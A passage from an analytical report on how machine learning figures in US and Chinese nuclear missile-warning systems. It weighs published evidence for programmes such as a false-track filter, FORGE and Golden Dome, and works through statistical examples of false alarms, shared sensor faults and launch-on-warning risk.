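Other figures fit the right-hand column better. The colonel's estimate works out to roughly 33 events of interest per missile. In *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, Grim quotes a general's count of "thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events" over two years, which suggests closer to ten infrared events per launch.

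The most likely explanation is that the 6,500 and the 1,200 are counts of different things. The 1,200 might include tracks that older software discards before a crew sees them, in which case 500 launches a month would come with some 600,000 false tracks. The true mix of real and false tracks is unpublished, so after the filter's 80 per cent reduction, the tracks left on a crew's screen could be almost all false, or nearly a third of them could be real missiles.

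### What zero misses proves

The same uncertainty affects the claim that the filter discarded no real event, because that claim is weaker if the test included few real events. If the 100,000 tracks had the mix that the announcements imply, only about 83 were real.

Let *m* be the fraction of real tracks that the filter would discard in the long run. If each track is an independent draw from the same population, the probability that the filter discards none of 83 is (1 − *m*)⁸³. A filter that discards one real track in 100 would therefore have a 43 per cent chance of passing the test without a miss. The probability falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3.5 per cent. Statisticians often use a shortcut, dividing three by the number of cases, which gives 3.6 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the test rules out miss rates above about 3.6 per cent, but the real rate could be far lower.

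More real tracks would lower the ceiling quickly. With 500 real events in every 6,500, the test would have contained about 7,700 real tracks, and the ceiling would be 0.04 per cent. Developers often add extra examples of a rare category, and if that made half the tracks real, the ceiling would be 0.006 per cent. But the study may have used most of its tracks for training. If it held back only 20,000 for testing, with the mix that the announcements imply, about 17 of those would be real and the ceiling would rise to roughly 16 per cent.

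If the software handles 6,500 tracks a month, 100,000 tracks is about 15 months of work. If those tracks had the ordinary mix and all of them served as test cases, a clean result is compatible with an average of up to three misses in 15 months, or a little over two a year. This holds whether there are five real events a month or 500. If the software handles 600,000 tracks a month, the test covered only about five days of work, and the same clean result would allow more than 200 misses a year.

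An average also doesn't show which missiles the filter would miss. These are probably the small or unusual ones, so the filter could miss even an attack by many missiles. If it had a 3.6 per cent chance of discarding each of ten missiles independently, it would almost never discard all ten. But ten missiles of the same new type, fired under the same cloud, could all get the same low score.

The labels may contain errors too. Kane writes that operational data logs informed the algorithms. If a crew once dismissed a real launch as clutter and nobody corrected the log, the filter would learn to dismiss similar launches, and the test would count each dismissal as correct. Later evidence, such as an impact or a government's announcement, would expose most such mistakes, but perhaps not one involving a little-noticed test of a small missile.

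### What a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds, the number of real tracks for each false one:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the track is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

This rule applies to the filter itself. If the filter passes every real track and 20 per cent of false ones, the fraction in brackets is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, so odds of 1 to 1,200 become 1 to 240.

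Stronger evidence has to come from a sensor that rarely produces false tracks from the same clutter. One candidate is the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the Space Force accepted for operations in December 2025 (U.S. Space Force, *CFC LRDR operational acceptance*, 2025). To use invented rates, suppose a radar confirms 99 per cent of real missiles and wrongly confirms one false track in 1,000, perhaps because a satellite passes through the right part of the sky. The fraction is now 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, and odds of 1 to 240 that the track is a real missile become about 4 to 1.

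At the 1,200-to-1 ratio, the filter would pass about 65 real events and 15,600 false tracks a year. The radar would confirm 64 of the real events and 16 of the false tracks, so 80 per cent of the confirmed tracks would be real. Without the filter, the radar would confirm 78 false tracks, and 45 per cent of the confirmed tracks would be real. Adding a third sensor to the filter and radar, as good as the radar and with errors independent of both, would raise the share above 99.9 per cent.

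Requiring confirmation from both sensors means missing any real missile that the radar fails to detect, as well as those the filter wrongly rejects. The calculation also assumes that every track comes within the radar's view, but a radar in Alaska can't detect a short-range missile in Ukraine or the Middle East. The absence of an echo is evidence against a track only if the missile should already have risen above the radar's horizon.

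### When the sensors share a fault

Those figures assume independent errors. If a fault in a shared computer instead creates some of the false tracks and puts them in both the infrared and radar data, the radar will appear to confirm all of those tracks, however good its antenna is.

| Share of false tracks caused by the common fault | False tracks confirmed a year | Real share of confirmed tracks |
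|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 171 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,573 | 4% |
| All | 15,587 | 0.4% |

A shared fault that causes only one false track in 100 is enough to make most confirmed tracks false. Cutting the radar's own error rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, would raise the real share in that row only from 27 to 29 per cent, because the shared fault already accounts for nearly all the false confirmations. With a shared fault at that rate, confirmation by even a perfect radar can multiply the odds that a track is real by no more than 100. Spending on separating the computers and communication lines would do more good than spending on a better radar.

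Shared training data can produce the same effect without any equipment failing. Suppose engineers train a second radar-track classifier on the same past launches. Both classifiers would rely on speed, altitude and motion, so both could label a missile's track as false if it follows an unfamiliar path.

Suppose each classifier misses one real missile in 100, and the crew examines any track that either one passes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same missile once in 10,000 launches. If half of each classifier's misses are missiles of types absent from both training sets, both miss about one launch in 200, 50 times as often. Stengel's plan to add new weapons to the training data would help only after somebody had recognised the first examples. Engineers could test for this by removing every launch of one missile type from the training data and checking whether the two classifiers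 then miss the same missiles of that type.

### A real launch and an attack

Even with perfect sensors and no shared faults, these calculations give only the probability that a missile has taken off. None of the real launches in recent years was a nuclear attack. They include the 11,000 launches in the Ukraine war, the roughly 200 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in October 2024, and North Korea's test flights.

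A second sensor does little to distinguish a missile test from an attack. An infrared satellite and a radar would confirm an ICBM test about as readily as an attack with the same missile, so the likelihood ratio of attack to test in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The number of missiles and their predicted impact points can change those odds a great deal, but the filter only classifies tracks as real or false.

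## United States programmes and the evidence for them

The United States probably publishes more about its missile warning than any other nuclear-armed state, but it does not list the software its crews use. Outsiders have to work that out from evidence that varies greatly in strength. This evidence falls into four grades, from strongest to weakest: official statements such as press releases and testimony, procurement records such as contract notices, technical publications such as research papers, and outside inference.

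Official statements describe what a government operates or plans. The best ones name a unit, a system and the date the unit began using it. A general who tells Congress that a command "will use" AI has only described a plan. Officials may also exaggerate their use of AI to win money for a programme, or play it down to calm public fears about nuclear weapons.

Procurement records, such as budget lines, requests for proposals and contracts, show what a government wanted and sometimes what it paid for. They don't show that a system works, because military software often arrives late or not at all. A technical publication shows that a method worked on the data used to test it, which may be very different from the data a warning centre receives. Outside inference means conclusions analysts draw from indirect signs or private conversations. These may well be right, but readers usually can't check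 them.

The label "AI" is unreliable at every grade of evidence. A contractor can apply it to the kind of rule-based automation that warning systems have used since the 1960s, and a press officer can call a trained classifier "advanced analytics". A description of the software's training data and testing is better evidence of machine learning. The false-track filter clearly meets this standard, though nobody has publicly confirmed that crews use it. The main ground system for the warning satellites is publicly confirmed to be in use, but no such description of it is available.

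### FORGE, the new satellite ground system

Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the Space Force's new ground system for its missile-warning satellites. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders describes four parts: the hardware and framework that the software runs on, the data processing, the satellite controls, and the ground stations. FORGE began as a prototype under a contract signed in August 2020.

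The older ground system was designed for a few large satellites in high orbits. The Pentagon plans to add many smaller ones in low and medium orbits, which could follow a hypersonic glider after its rocket burns out. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages FORGE, told Sodders that the older system alone could not process the data from so many satellites. FORGE also has to accept data from the remaining satellites of a series first launched in the 1970s, because switching off any sensor would weaken current operations.

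The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the FORGE hardware in April 2024 and the data-processing software on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command announced that the software would make the system more accurate and let it run "at a faster cadence". It also described the software's "containerized format" as "more automated" with the infrared sensors. Containers package programs so that engineers can install and update them without rebuilding the underlying computers. "More automated" therefore probably refers to ordinary computer administration and is poor evidence of a model that sorts missiles from clutter.

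Neither the announcement nor Sodders's article mentions AI or machine learning. A public affairs office would normally have advertised an AI feature in 2025, so the omission is slight evidence that FORGE has none. However, the military might classify such a feature, and contract documents are often more specific than press articles. FORGE is the natural place to put the false-track filter. It is in use, but no machine learning in it has been publicly documented so far.

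At Buckley, FORGE first served a centre that supplies technical intelligence and a picture of regional conflicts, and the 2025 acceptance did not put it in charge of strategic warning. Sodders says that by early 2027 FORGE will support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron in a round-the-clock "no-fail mission". Until then, the older ground system presumably provides most of the warning that could lead to a call to the President. Starting with regional warning makes sense because frequent launches give crews many chances to find faults.

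Groller expects FORGE to later take in data from ground sensors, including the early-warning radars, and this step may matter more than anything described above. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who oversees the ground systems, gave Sodders the example of matching an infrared satellite's detection to radar data. Medeiros complained that data used to sit in separate systems, whereas FORGE will process all of it centrally.

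Central processing should produce better tracks and faster confirmation. But it also passes the infrared and radar reports through the same software, so a single fault could affect both and undermine the two-sensor rule. Even without machine learning, a wrong clock setting or a faulty rule for matching tracks could do this. The usual remedy is to keep a second route that carries the radar's own reports to the command centres and bypasses the shared software. Sodders's article does not discuss whether the Space Force will keep one.

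Groller also said that FORGE should never be finished, because engineers will keep adding sensors and updating the software. A routine update could therefore introduce a trained model without any announcement. Continual changes also make old test results less useful. If a filter passes a test in March and engineers change the tracking software that feeds it in June, the filter receives different inputs, and testers have to measure its error rate again.

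### A request for scored alerts

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies to propose a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The system would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of space and missile threats. Peck reported on this procurement request about two weeks before proposals were due. The request shows that the Pentagon wanted such a system, but not whether it has bought one.

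Peck presents the system as a tool for missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Nothing he quotes from the request concerns nuclear command or a President's decision, but the system is still relevant to early warning because missile defence and nuclear warning use many of the same sensors.

According to the request, existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats up to date. The new software would issue "confidence-scored alerts" and must display a result within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. That limit suits missile defence better than nuclear warning. In Blair's reconstruction, crews take about three minutes from the first satellite data to state their confidence, so a few seconds of computing would barely change the time a President has to decide. Those seconds matter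 much more to an interceptor, because a warhead moving at seven kilometres per second travels 35 kilometres in five seconds.

The software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, about as much as one high-definition video stream. That is very little for software meant to use several kinds of sensor at once, so other programs have probably processed most of the data first. If so, their mistakes would affect its results, and it would lack any tracks they had discarded.

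The software must also handle bursts of up to five gigabytes, about 170 to 250 times the data of a normal minute. At its normal processing rate, it would take three to four hours to clear such a burst, so it needs a great deal of spare capacity to meet the five-second limit. A large missile attack is an obvious cause of a burst, and only simulations could show whether the scores stayed accurate when hundreds of objects appeared at once.

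The request allows for three ways of using the alerts. With an analyst in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts, while with a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. In an automated workflow, one program passes its result directly to another. The request specifies connections that could "drive automated command-and-control" software in this way, which might mean aiming an interceptor or just pointing a second radar at the right part of the sky. Buyers could choose any of the three after delivery, so how much a person checks would depend on the settings and operating rules, which militaries rarely publish, rather than on the software's design.

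Companies must show improvements in "event detection, characterization, and attribution", and engineers can usually check all three against what they learn later. Another aim of the request is to uncover "predictive threat behaviors". Predicting what an adversary will do next is much closer to judging an attack, where far less evidence supports a confidence score.

One advantage of scores over a plain yes or no is that different users can apply different thresholds. An interceptor crew can reasonably act on a track that is probably false, because wasting an interceptor does far less harm than missing a warhead, but nobody should brief a President on a nuclear response on such weak evidence. If the Pentagon later sent the same alerts to nuclear command centres, staff there would need to see the original score and know what it measured, not just a red symbol based on a threshold chosen for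 interceptor crews.

Peck also mentions two industrial partnerships on AI for missile defence, one between Northrop Grumman and the AI company Camgian and the other between BAE and Scale AI. A partnership announcement is weaker evidence than a procurement record because it doesn't show that any government has bought the product.

### What Strategic Command's leaders have said

Strategic Command oversees the whole NC3 network, so its commanders' remarks about AI attract attention, but it does not run the warning sensors or buy their software. The Senate Armed Services Committee described the division of responsibilities in written questions to Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command. Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the combined warning and attack-assessment system, while Space Command has the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer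 system that fuses the sensor data.

Correll, in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, added that the armed services and support agencies provide the equipment, and he opposed authorising Strategic Command's own NC3 centre to buy it. The command sets requirements, certifies systems for operation and tests the network from end to end. It could presumably object to a machine-learning model in the warning chain, but another organisation would have to install the model. Hays thinks too many bodies share responsibility for modernising NC3, which is one reason a commander's enthusiasm may take years to lead to new equipment.

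Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in a 2024 speech published by U.S. Strategic Command that the enterprise was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI. In written testimony to the Senate on 26 March 2025, he said that the command "will use" AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and promised to keep a human in the loop.

The rest of that passage is more cautious than the headline. Cotton wanted data scientists with AI expertise and computing platforms that work at several levels of secrecy. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that AI still had little or no place in the parts he had in mind. Hays reads the same testimony as a sign of growing momentum, which is compatible with this because a programme can gain momentum before it produces results.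 Hays also points out that many NC3 components use analogue technology that the military is only now replacing. A machine-learning model can't use readings from these components until they are converted to digital form.

It is also unclear which function of NC3 Cotton had in mind. The testimony divides NC3 into three functions, Detect, Decide and Direct. Detect covers satellites, radars and intelligence, and includes both warning and attack assessment. Decide covers the systems that give the President and advisers time to consider their options. A promise to speed up human decisions seems to fit Decide best, and software that sorts response options could fulfil it without handling sensor data.

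The testimony is more specific about computer security. Cotton described a pilot project, ordered by Congress, to monitor NC3 networks for intruders, and wanted to add AI and machine learning in a "tailored" way to improve awareness and response. This would protect early warning indirectly, because an intruder who can alter warning data is a serious danger. But detecting unusual network traffic is a different task from interpreting missile launches, and reports of "AI in NC3" that don't separate the two are misleading.

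TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* covers a 2025 panel where other officers, from the Air Force and Space Force, discussed how AI could help process intelligence, manage maintenance and get orders through quickly and securely. They described what AI might do and did not name any system that crews were using for warning.

In written answers, Correll favoured adding "non-traditional" sensors, meaning ones outside the established network, and expected data from more sources to make warnings more accurate. Engineers often use machine learning to interpret data from such different sources, though Correll did not propose it in the answer on sensors. Crews know from decades of use how the established sensors behave, but they would have to learn how often a new one is wrong, and whether its errors are independent of a satellite's, before giving much weight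 to agreement between the two.

By August 2026 Correll was in command, and he spoke about AI at more length at a military intelligence conference in Tampa, which Breaking Defense covered in *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the first nation to harness AI responsibly, in areas including sensing, analysis and command, would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He called for combining space sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better, and said that AI would help people with key decisions without replacing them.

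Correll told the audience that AI could detect signs of change long before a human analyst, leaving more time to warn leaders. Correll was referring to signs of preparation, not missiles in flight, and evidence that AI is used for one task should not count as evidence that it is used for the other.

Correll also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" on integrating and deploying new technology, and that too many tools remained demonstrations. He was speaking about military technology in general, so his remark doesn't prove that AI is missing from missile warning. But it is consistent with Cotton's testimony 17 months earlier, and neither commander pointed to a machine-learning system that warning crews already relied on.

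### The January 2026 strategy and Golden Dome

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole US military. It calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven leading projects, including AI agents for battle management and a platform called GenAI.mil that gives staff access to commercial AI models. None has missile warning as its stated purpose. The strategy matters to early warning mainly because it rewards commands for adopting AI quickly, while a warning system needs long testing before anyone should trust it.

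GovCIO Media reports that GenAI.mil has nearly 2 million users. This shows how quickly the military can spread a general-purpose tool, but not which software warning centres use. Staff there could still use a chatbot to draft or summarise unclassified material, and doing so may shape what they later expect from warning software.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a more likely user of AI that processes missile tracks. It is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and other advanced attacks on the United States, and to guarantee a second-strike capability. A defence against many missiles has to match interceptors to targets faster than people can unaided. The Defense Innovation Unit's software would suit that task, although Peck reports no link between the software and Golden Dome.

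Cotton wrote that Strategic Command's work on Golden Dome involved assessing missile threats and choosing locations to defend. Correll listed the programme manager's concerns as the system's architecture, scope and use of radio frequencies, and did not mention AI among them. He also said that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements for warning and attack assessment. The shield and the nuclear warning system will therefore share at least some preparatory work.

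That link could raise or lower nuclear risk. New sensors bought for the shield would give warning crews more chances to confirm or reject a track, and a shield that protected the silos would reduce the pressure to launch on warning. But warning crews would receive more false tracks if doubtful tracks that are good enough for interceptor crews reached them without another check.

### Claims that AI is already in use

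Some outside experts go further than the commanders. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that workshop participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Its proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* refers to "simpler forms of AI" in areas including early-warning sensors.

This is an inference by outsiders, though they may know more than they can publish. The two claims come from one organisation and may share sources, so the second adds little to the first. The claim is certainly true, and has been for decades, if "simpler" includes software that compares a heat signature with a preset threshold. If the word means trained classifiers, the false-track filter makes the claim plausible, but the public record does not confirm it.

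The workshop's participants worried less about AI results that people have time to check than about results that nobody can check before a rapid decision. By that standard, predicting when a radar part will fail is fairly safe. A model that scores tracks falls in between, because crews can review its mistakes without time pressure in peacetime but would have only minutes during an attack.

The table sets out the American programmes by what each would do. "Plan" marks an official statement about the future.

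| Function | Programme | Grade of evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering false missile tracks | False Track Reduction using Machine Learning | Official statement | Tested successfully; use by crews unconfirmed |
| Processing infrared satellite data for regional conflicts | FORGE | Official statement | Accepted at Buckley in September 2025; no machine learning documented |
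| Processing satellite data for strategic warning | FORGE | Official statement (plan) | Due by early 2027; no machine learning documented |
| Combining satellite and radar data | FORGE | Official statement (plan) | No date given; no machine learning documented |
| Fusing sensor data and intelligence into scored alerts | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Procurement record | Proposals were due in September 2026; not described as nuclear |
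| Finding intruders on NC3 networks | Cyber Instrumentation Pilot | Official statement | Pilot project; AI intended for NC3 network defence |
| Spotting signs of preparation | None named | Official statement (plan) | An aim that Correll described in August 2026 |
| Supporting leaders' decisions | Unnamed tools | Official statement | In development in 2024; use unconfirmed |
| Matching interceptors to missiles | Golden Dome | Outside inference | AI role likely; no link to nuclear warning software documented |
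| Processing signals from warning sensors | None named | Outside inference | Reportedly in use; may be rule-based automation |

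## What is known about China

China publishes far less about its warning system than the United States does, so much of what outsiders know comes from the American government. According to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the U.S. Department of Defense wrote for Congress, China added two satellites, probably with infrared sensors, to its warning network in 2024 and early 2025. It also has several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can detect a missile thousands of kilometres away. The satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, which is close to the timing in Blair's American schedule.

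A Pentagon report is an official statement about American programmes, but its claims about Chinese programmes are inferences made from outside China, possibly supported by secret intelligence. The Chinese government describes at least one satellite in the same series as a test of communications technology.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, cites a US-commissioned study of how the Commission would control a nuclear campaign. According to the study, the Commission would most likely send orders straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands. Regional command posts, however, would probably collect and analyse warning data. If so, officers outside Beijing could shape the attack assessment before the Commission receives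 it. Public sources do not establish who makes that assessment.

### Signs of a launch-on-warning posture

The English text of China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the nuclear capabilities that China is improving. A 2015 Chinese defence white paper used similar wording, and Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, took that paper as a hint that China might be developing a warning system.

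The Pentagon believes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning. The white paper's section on nuclear policy does not mention any such plan, and the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* concludes that the text falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

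The white paper also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and commits the armed forces in general to "striking only after being attacked". Launch on warning is compatible with these commitments if an attack is considered to begin when the enemy's missiles take off, but not if it begins when they land. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even though it believed it was retaliating.

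Some physical evidence supports the Pentagon's view. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, and the Arms Control Association notes a similar test in September 2023. China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs since 2020, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them now hold missiles. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, who discovered one of the silo fields, said in a report carried by WLRN (2026), a Florida radio station, that he had been unable to confirm any warheads there. Both could be right, since a missile can sit in a silo without its warhead, but such a missile would be useless for launch on warning.

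The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Chinese military textbooks and internal publications suggest higher alert levels for nuclear brigades and a possible shift to launch on warning. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, judges the shift likely but cannot tell how much verification China would require before firing. The equipment does not prove that China intends to launch on warning, because a state that planned to wait for the first explosions would also want to fire its remaining missiles quickly, before more warheads arrived.

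### Evidence for AI in the warning system

Most of the public evidence comes from Saalman's survey and from *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study of Chinese technical papers on missile detection.

| Reported work | Who and when | Evidence | Link to missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a hypersonic glider's course | Air Force Early Warning Academy, 2022 | Press report of research | Direct, but also useful for missile defence |
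| Deep learning to recognise targets, and smart sensors to combine data from several radars | A state missile manufacturer, from 2015 | Press report | Possible; the radars could have other uses |
| Data-fusion systems to be built into satellites | Orders from space-industry institutes and military space and cyber units, 2020 | Procurement record | Possible; the survey lists them under remote sensing |
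| An AI-based "early warning platform" | Contract with the company EverSec, 2020 | Procurement record | None; it warns of cyberattacks |
| Recognising ballistic missiles from several sensors with AI-assisted models | Authors affiliated with the military, 2017 and 2018 | Technical publication | Direct |
| Finding and suppressing the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites | Authors affiliated with the Early Warning Academy, 2019 and 2020 | Technical publication | Direct, though not necessarily AI |

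Chinese research papers are more directly about interpreting missile launches than the procurement records are. The records show orders for software that fuses data on a satellite, but such software could help find ships or missile launchers without processing data from a rocket plume. The orders are also six years old, and nothing public shows what became of them.

The Academy's most relevant work is on gliders. Saalman mentions it in a passage about guiding China's own missiles, although predicting a glider's path is normally a defender's task. To be useful, the software would have to handle turns, which Baradaran's simulated missile never made.

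Saalman's survey is a useful guide to institutions and contracts, but much of it is inference. Saalman writes in the summary that China "has integrated" AI in radars, early warning platforms and two types of bomber, but is more tentative in the chapter it summarizes. There, the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", a long-range missile is "a prime candidate" for it, and a cruise missile "potentially incorporates" it. The chapter cites a contract for only one early warning platform, EverSec's. Saalman acknowledges that information about AI's exact role in a system is not always available, and selected systems for their potential to use AI.

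Chinese military researchers have tried machine learning on missile warning, but no public document confirms that warning crews use the results. This lack of confirmation is hard to interpret because China is secretive. The United States announced its false-track filter before it was finished, whereas China might never announce one.

### Sensor fusion and the two-sensor check

China has both satellites and radars in service, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent types of sensor must confirm an attack. Richter and Tom doubt that China has adopted this rule. They argue that Chinese researchers want to merge sensor data into a single, fast assessment, which makes it harder to trace a warning back to each sensor. They also say these researchers expect AI to remove false alarms without slowing the response.

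Two other details support their concern. In an earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, Saalman found that the main worry was false negatives, which here means missed launches. Designers with that priority would choose a low reporting threshold and accept more false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

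Research on sensor fusion is only weak evidence that China lacks a two-sensor rule. The United States has such a rule, and American engineers are also combining infrared and radar data in FORGE. Engineers who write about recognition software have little reason to discuss what the Central Military Commission requires before a launch. Richter and Tom say that this is hard to judge with high confidence. They would change their minds if they found separate assessments for each type of sensor, or signs that fused results only advise the operators.

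### The New York Times review and the 90-second claim

In a New York Times article published on 23 November 2026, chief China correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. He found that military researchers fear American AI will make China's nuclear missiles easier to detect, track and strike, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

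Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute, wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This figure is unrelated to the 90 seconds in the Pentagon report, which is the time a Chinese satellite needs to detect a launch.

The claim is hard to credit as a forecast of how the United States would respond to an attack. In Blair's schedule, the warning teams report at minute four and the radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. Better software can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. If the 90 seconds began at launch, the President would have to decide before the warning teams had reported. If they began when the President joined the conference, staff could use AI to prepare the options faster, but only the President could choose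 to deliberate for less time. Nothing Cotton or Correll has said publicly suggests a plan to do either.

The researchers may have had an American first strike in mind, with the decision time counted from when US forces found a target. A faster decision would then help, but the missile's flight time would limit the benefit. If the missile took 30 minutes to arrive, cutting the decision from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would shorten the time between discovery and explosion from 45 minutes to about 31. Even then, a launcher that drove off at 40 kilometres an hour when it was found would be about 21 kilometres away when the warhead exploded.

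A similar figure appears in Ding and Jiang's 2025 article *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, on how American military AI affects strategic stability between the US and China. They write that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the US military, cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use the figure to explain why commanders might hand part of a nuclear decision to software, but 20 seconds is a plausible time for assigning a target to a conventional weapon, not for a President's decision on nuclear war.

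It is unclear how far such writings reflect the views of China's leaders. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* examined the Chinese sources behind an earlier *New York Times* article and found little evidence of the major change in doctrine that they were supposed to show. Cheng cautions that available military texts do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views, and that nuclear experts may have little influence under Xi. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear policy, so publication suggests that officials find a view at least acceptable. Buckley's review is therefore good evidence of a worry among researchers, but weaker evidence of why China builds what it does.

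### How AI-aided targeting could lead to launch on warning

China relies on mobile missiles for a second strike. Ding and Jiang describe how the United States might find them by using AI to search satellite images and combine readings from sensors dropped by stealth drones. American missile defences, also improved by AI, could then stop many of the missiles that survived a first strike. Chinese leaders might therefore believe that an American first strike was more likely to succeed, and could respond by speeding up their warning system and adopting launch on warning.

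Even imperfect targeting can worry a government, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose China has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and American defences stop 80 per cent of incoming warheads.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Missiles that survive | Warheads that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 13% |
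| 99% | 1 | 0.2 | 82% |

Launch on warning is attractive because if China fired all 100 missiles before the attack landed, about 20 warheads would get through however good the targeting was. The last column assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a single good decoy design could fool the software at every site, and a breakthrough in detection could expose every launcher.

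This fear is older than the current AI boom. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported a similar warning from a RAND working group. According to Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that same year that AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation to upset the balance between major powers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also links the fear to launch on warning, but as one possible response, alongside a more varied nuclear force.

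The last step of the argument is the weakest, because China has other ways to protect its missiles. Chen and Zhu mention stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors. China can also put more missiles at sea. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that this is not far enough to reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes that China's submarines now carry a longer-range type.

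Launch on warning also does not protect against some of the attacks that AI makes easier. Stealth bombers and cruise missiles could hunt a launcher that had moved, and China's warning satellites might miss them because they give off far less heat than ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect such weapons mainly to shoot them down.

The timing suggests that AI did not start China's move towards faster warning. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, and attributes it mainly to concern about American missile defences and the ability of US forces to destroy Chinese missiles. The largest addition since then has been silos, which the United States can find in ordinary satellite photographs without AI. AI can still increase China's fear that US forces could destroy its missiles, especially the mobile ones, and can make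 it harder for a Chinese leader to abandon launch on warning.

### The Chinese case for better warning

Some Chinese authors expect better warning to make nuclear war less likely. Ding and Jiang recommend that China improve its warning and command systems. They say this would give leaders more time and more accurate information, and reduce the risk of misjudgement. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. Chen and Zhu, though concerned about targeting, also thought better reconnaissance could give credible information to governments that do not trust each other.

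A good argument for this view, which holds even if AI is imperfect, is that reliable sensors can show that no attack is under way. If a Chinese command post lost contact with a missile base during a crisis, leaders who saw no sign of an attack on satellites and radars could conclude that the cause was a broken cable.

Other Chinese writers are more doubtful. Lu Chuanying, who once headed a research centre on cyberspace governance, warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could leave people unsure whether to trust its conclusions in an emergency. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces makes false alarms more likely. Ding and Jiang themselves list faults in American nuclear AI, including scarce training data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. Those faults would affect Chinese software just as much, and Ding and Jiang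 do not explain why the same upgrade would be dangerous in the United States but stabilising in China.

Both arguments can be right, because better software can reduce the number of false alarms while launch on warning raises the chance that leaders act on one. Suppose that one false alarm a year reaches China's leaders, and that the chance they launch in response is one in 10,000 because they plan to wait for explosions. Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but a new launch-on-warning policy raises the chance of launching to one in 100 per alarm. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Without the policy change, the better software would cut the risk to one in 100,000.

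In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would not change this calculation, because the people deciding could still be acting on a false alarm. How much confirmation they would demand first matters more, and Cheng found no clear answer to that question.

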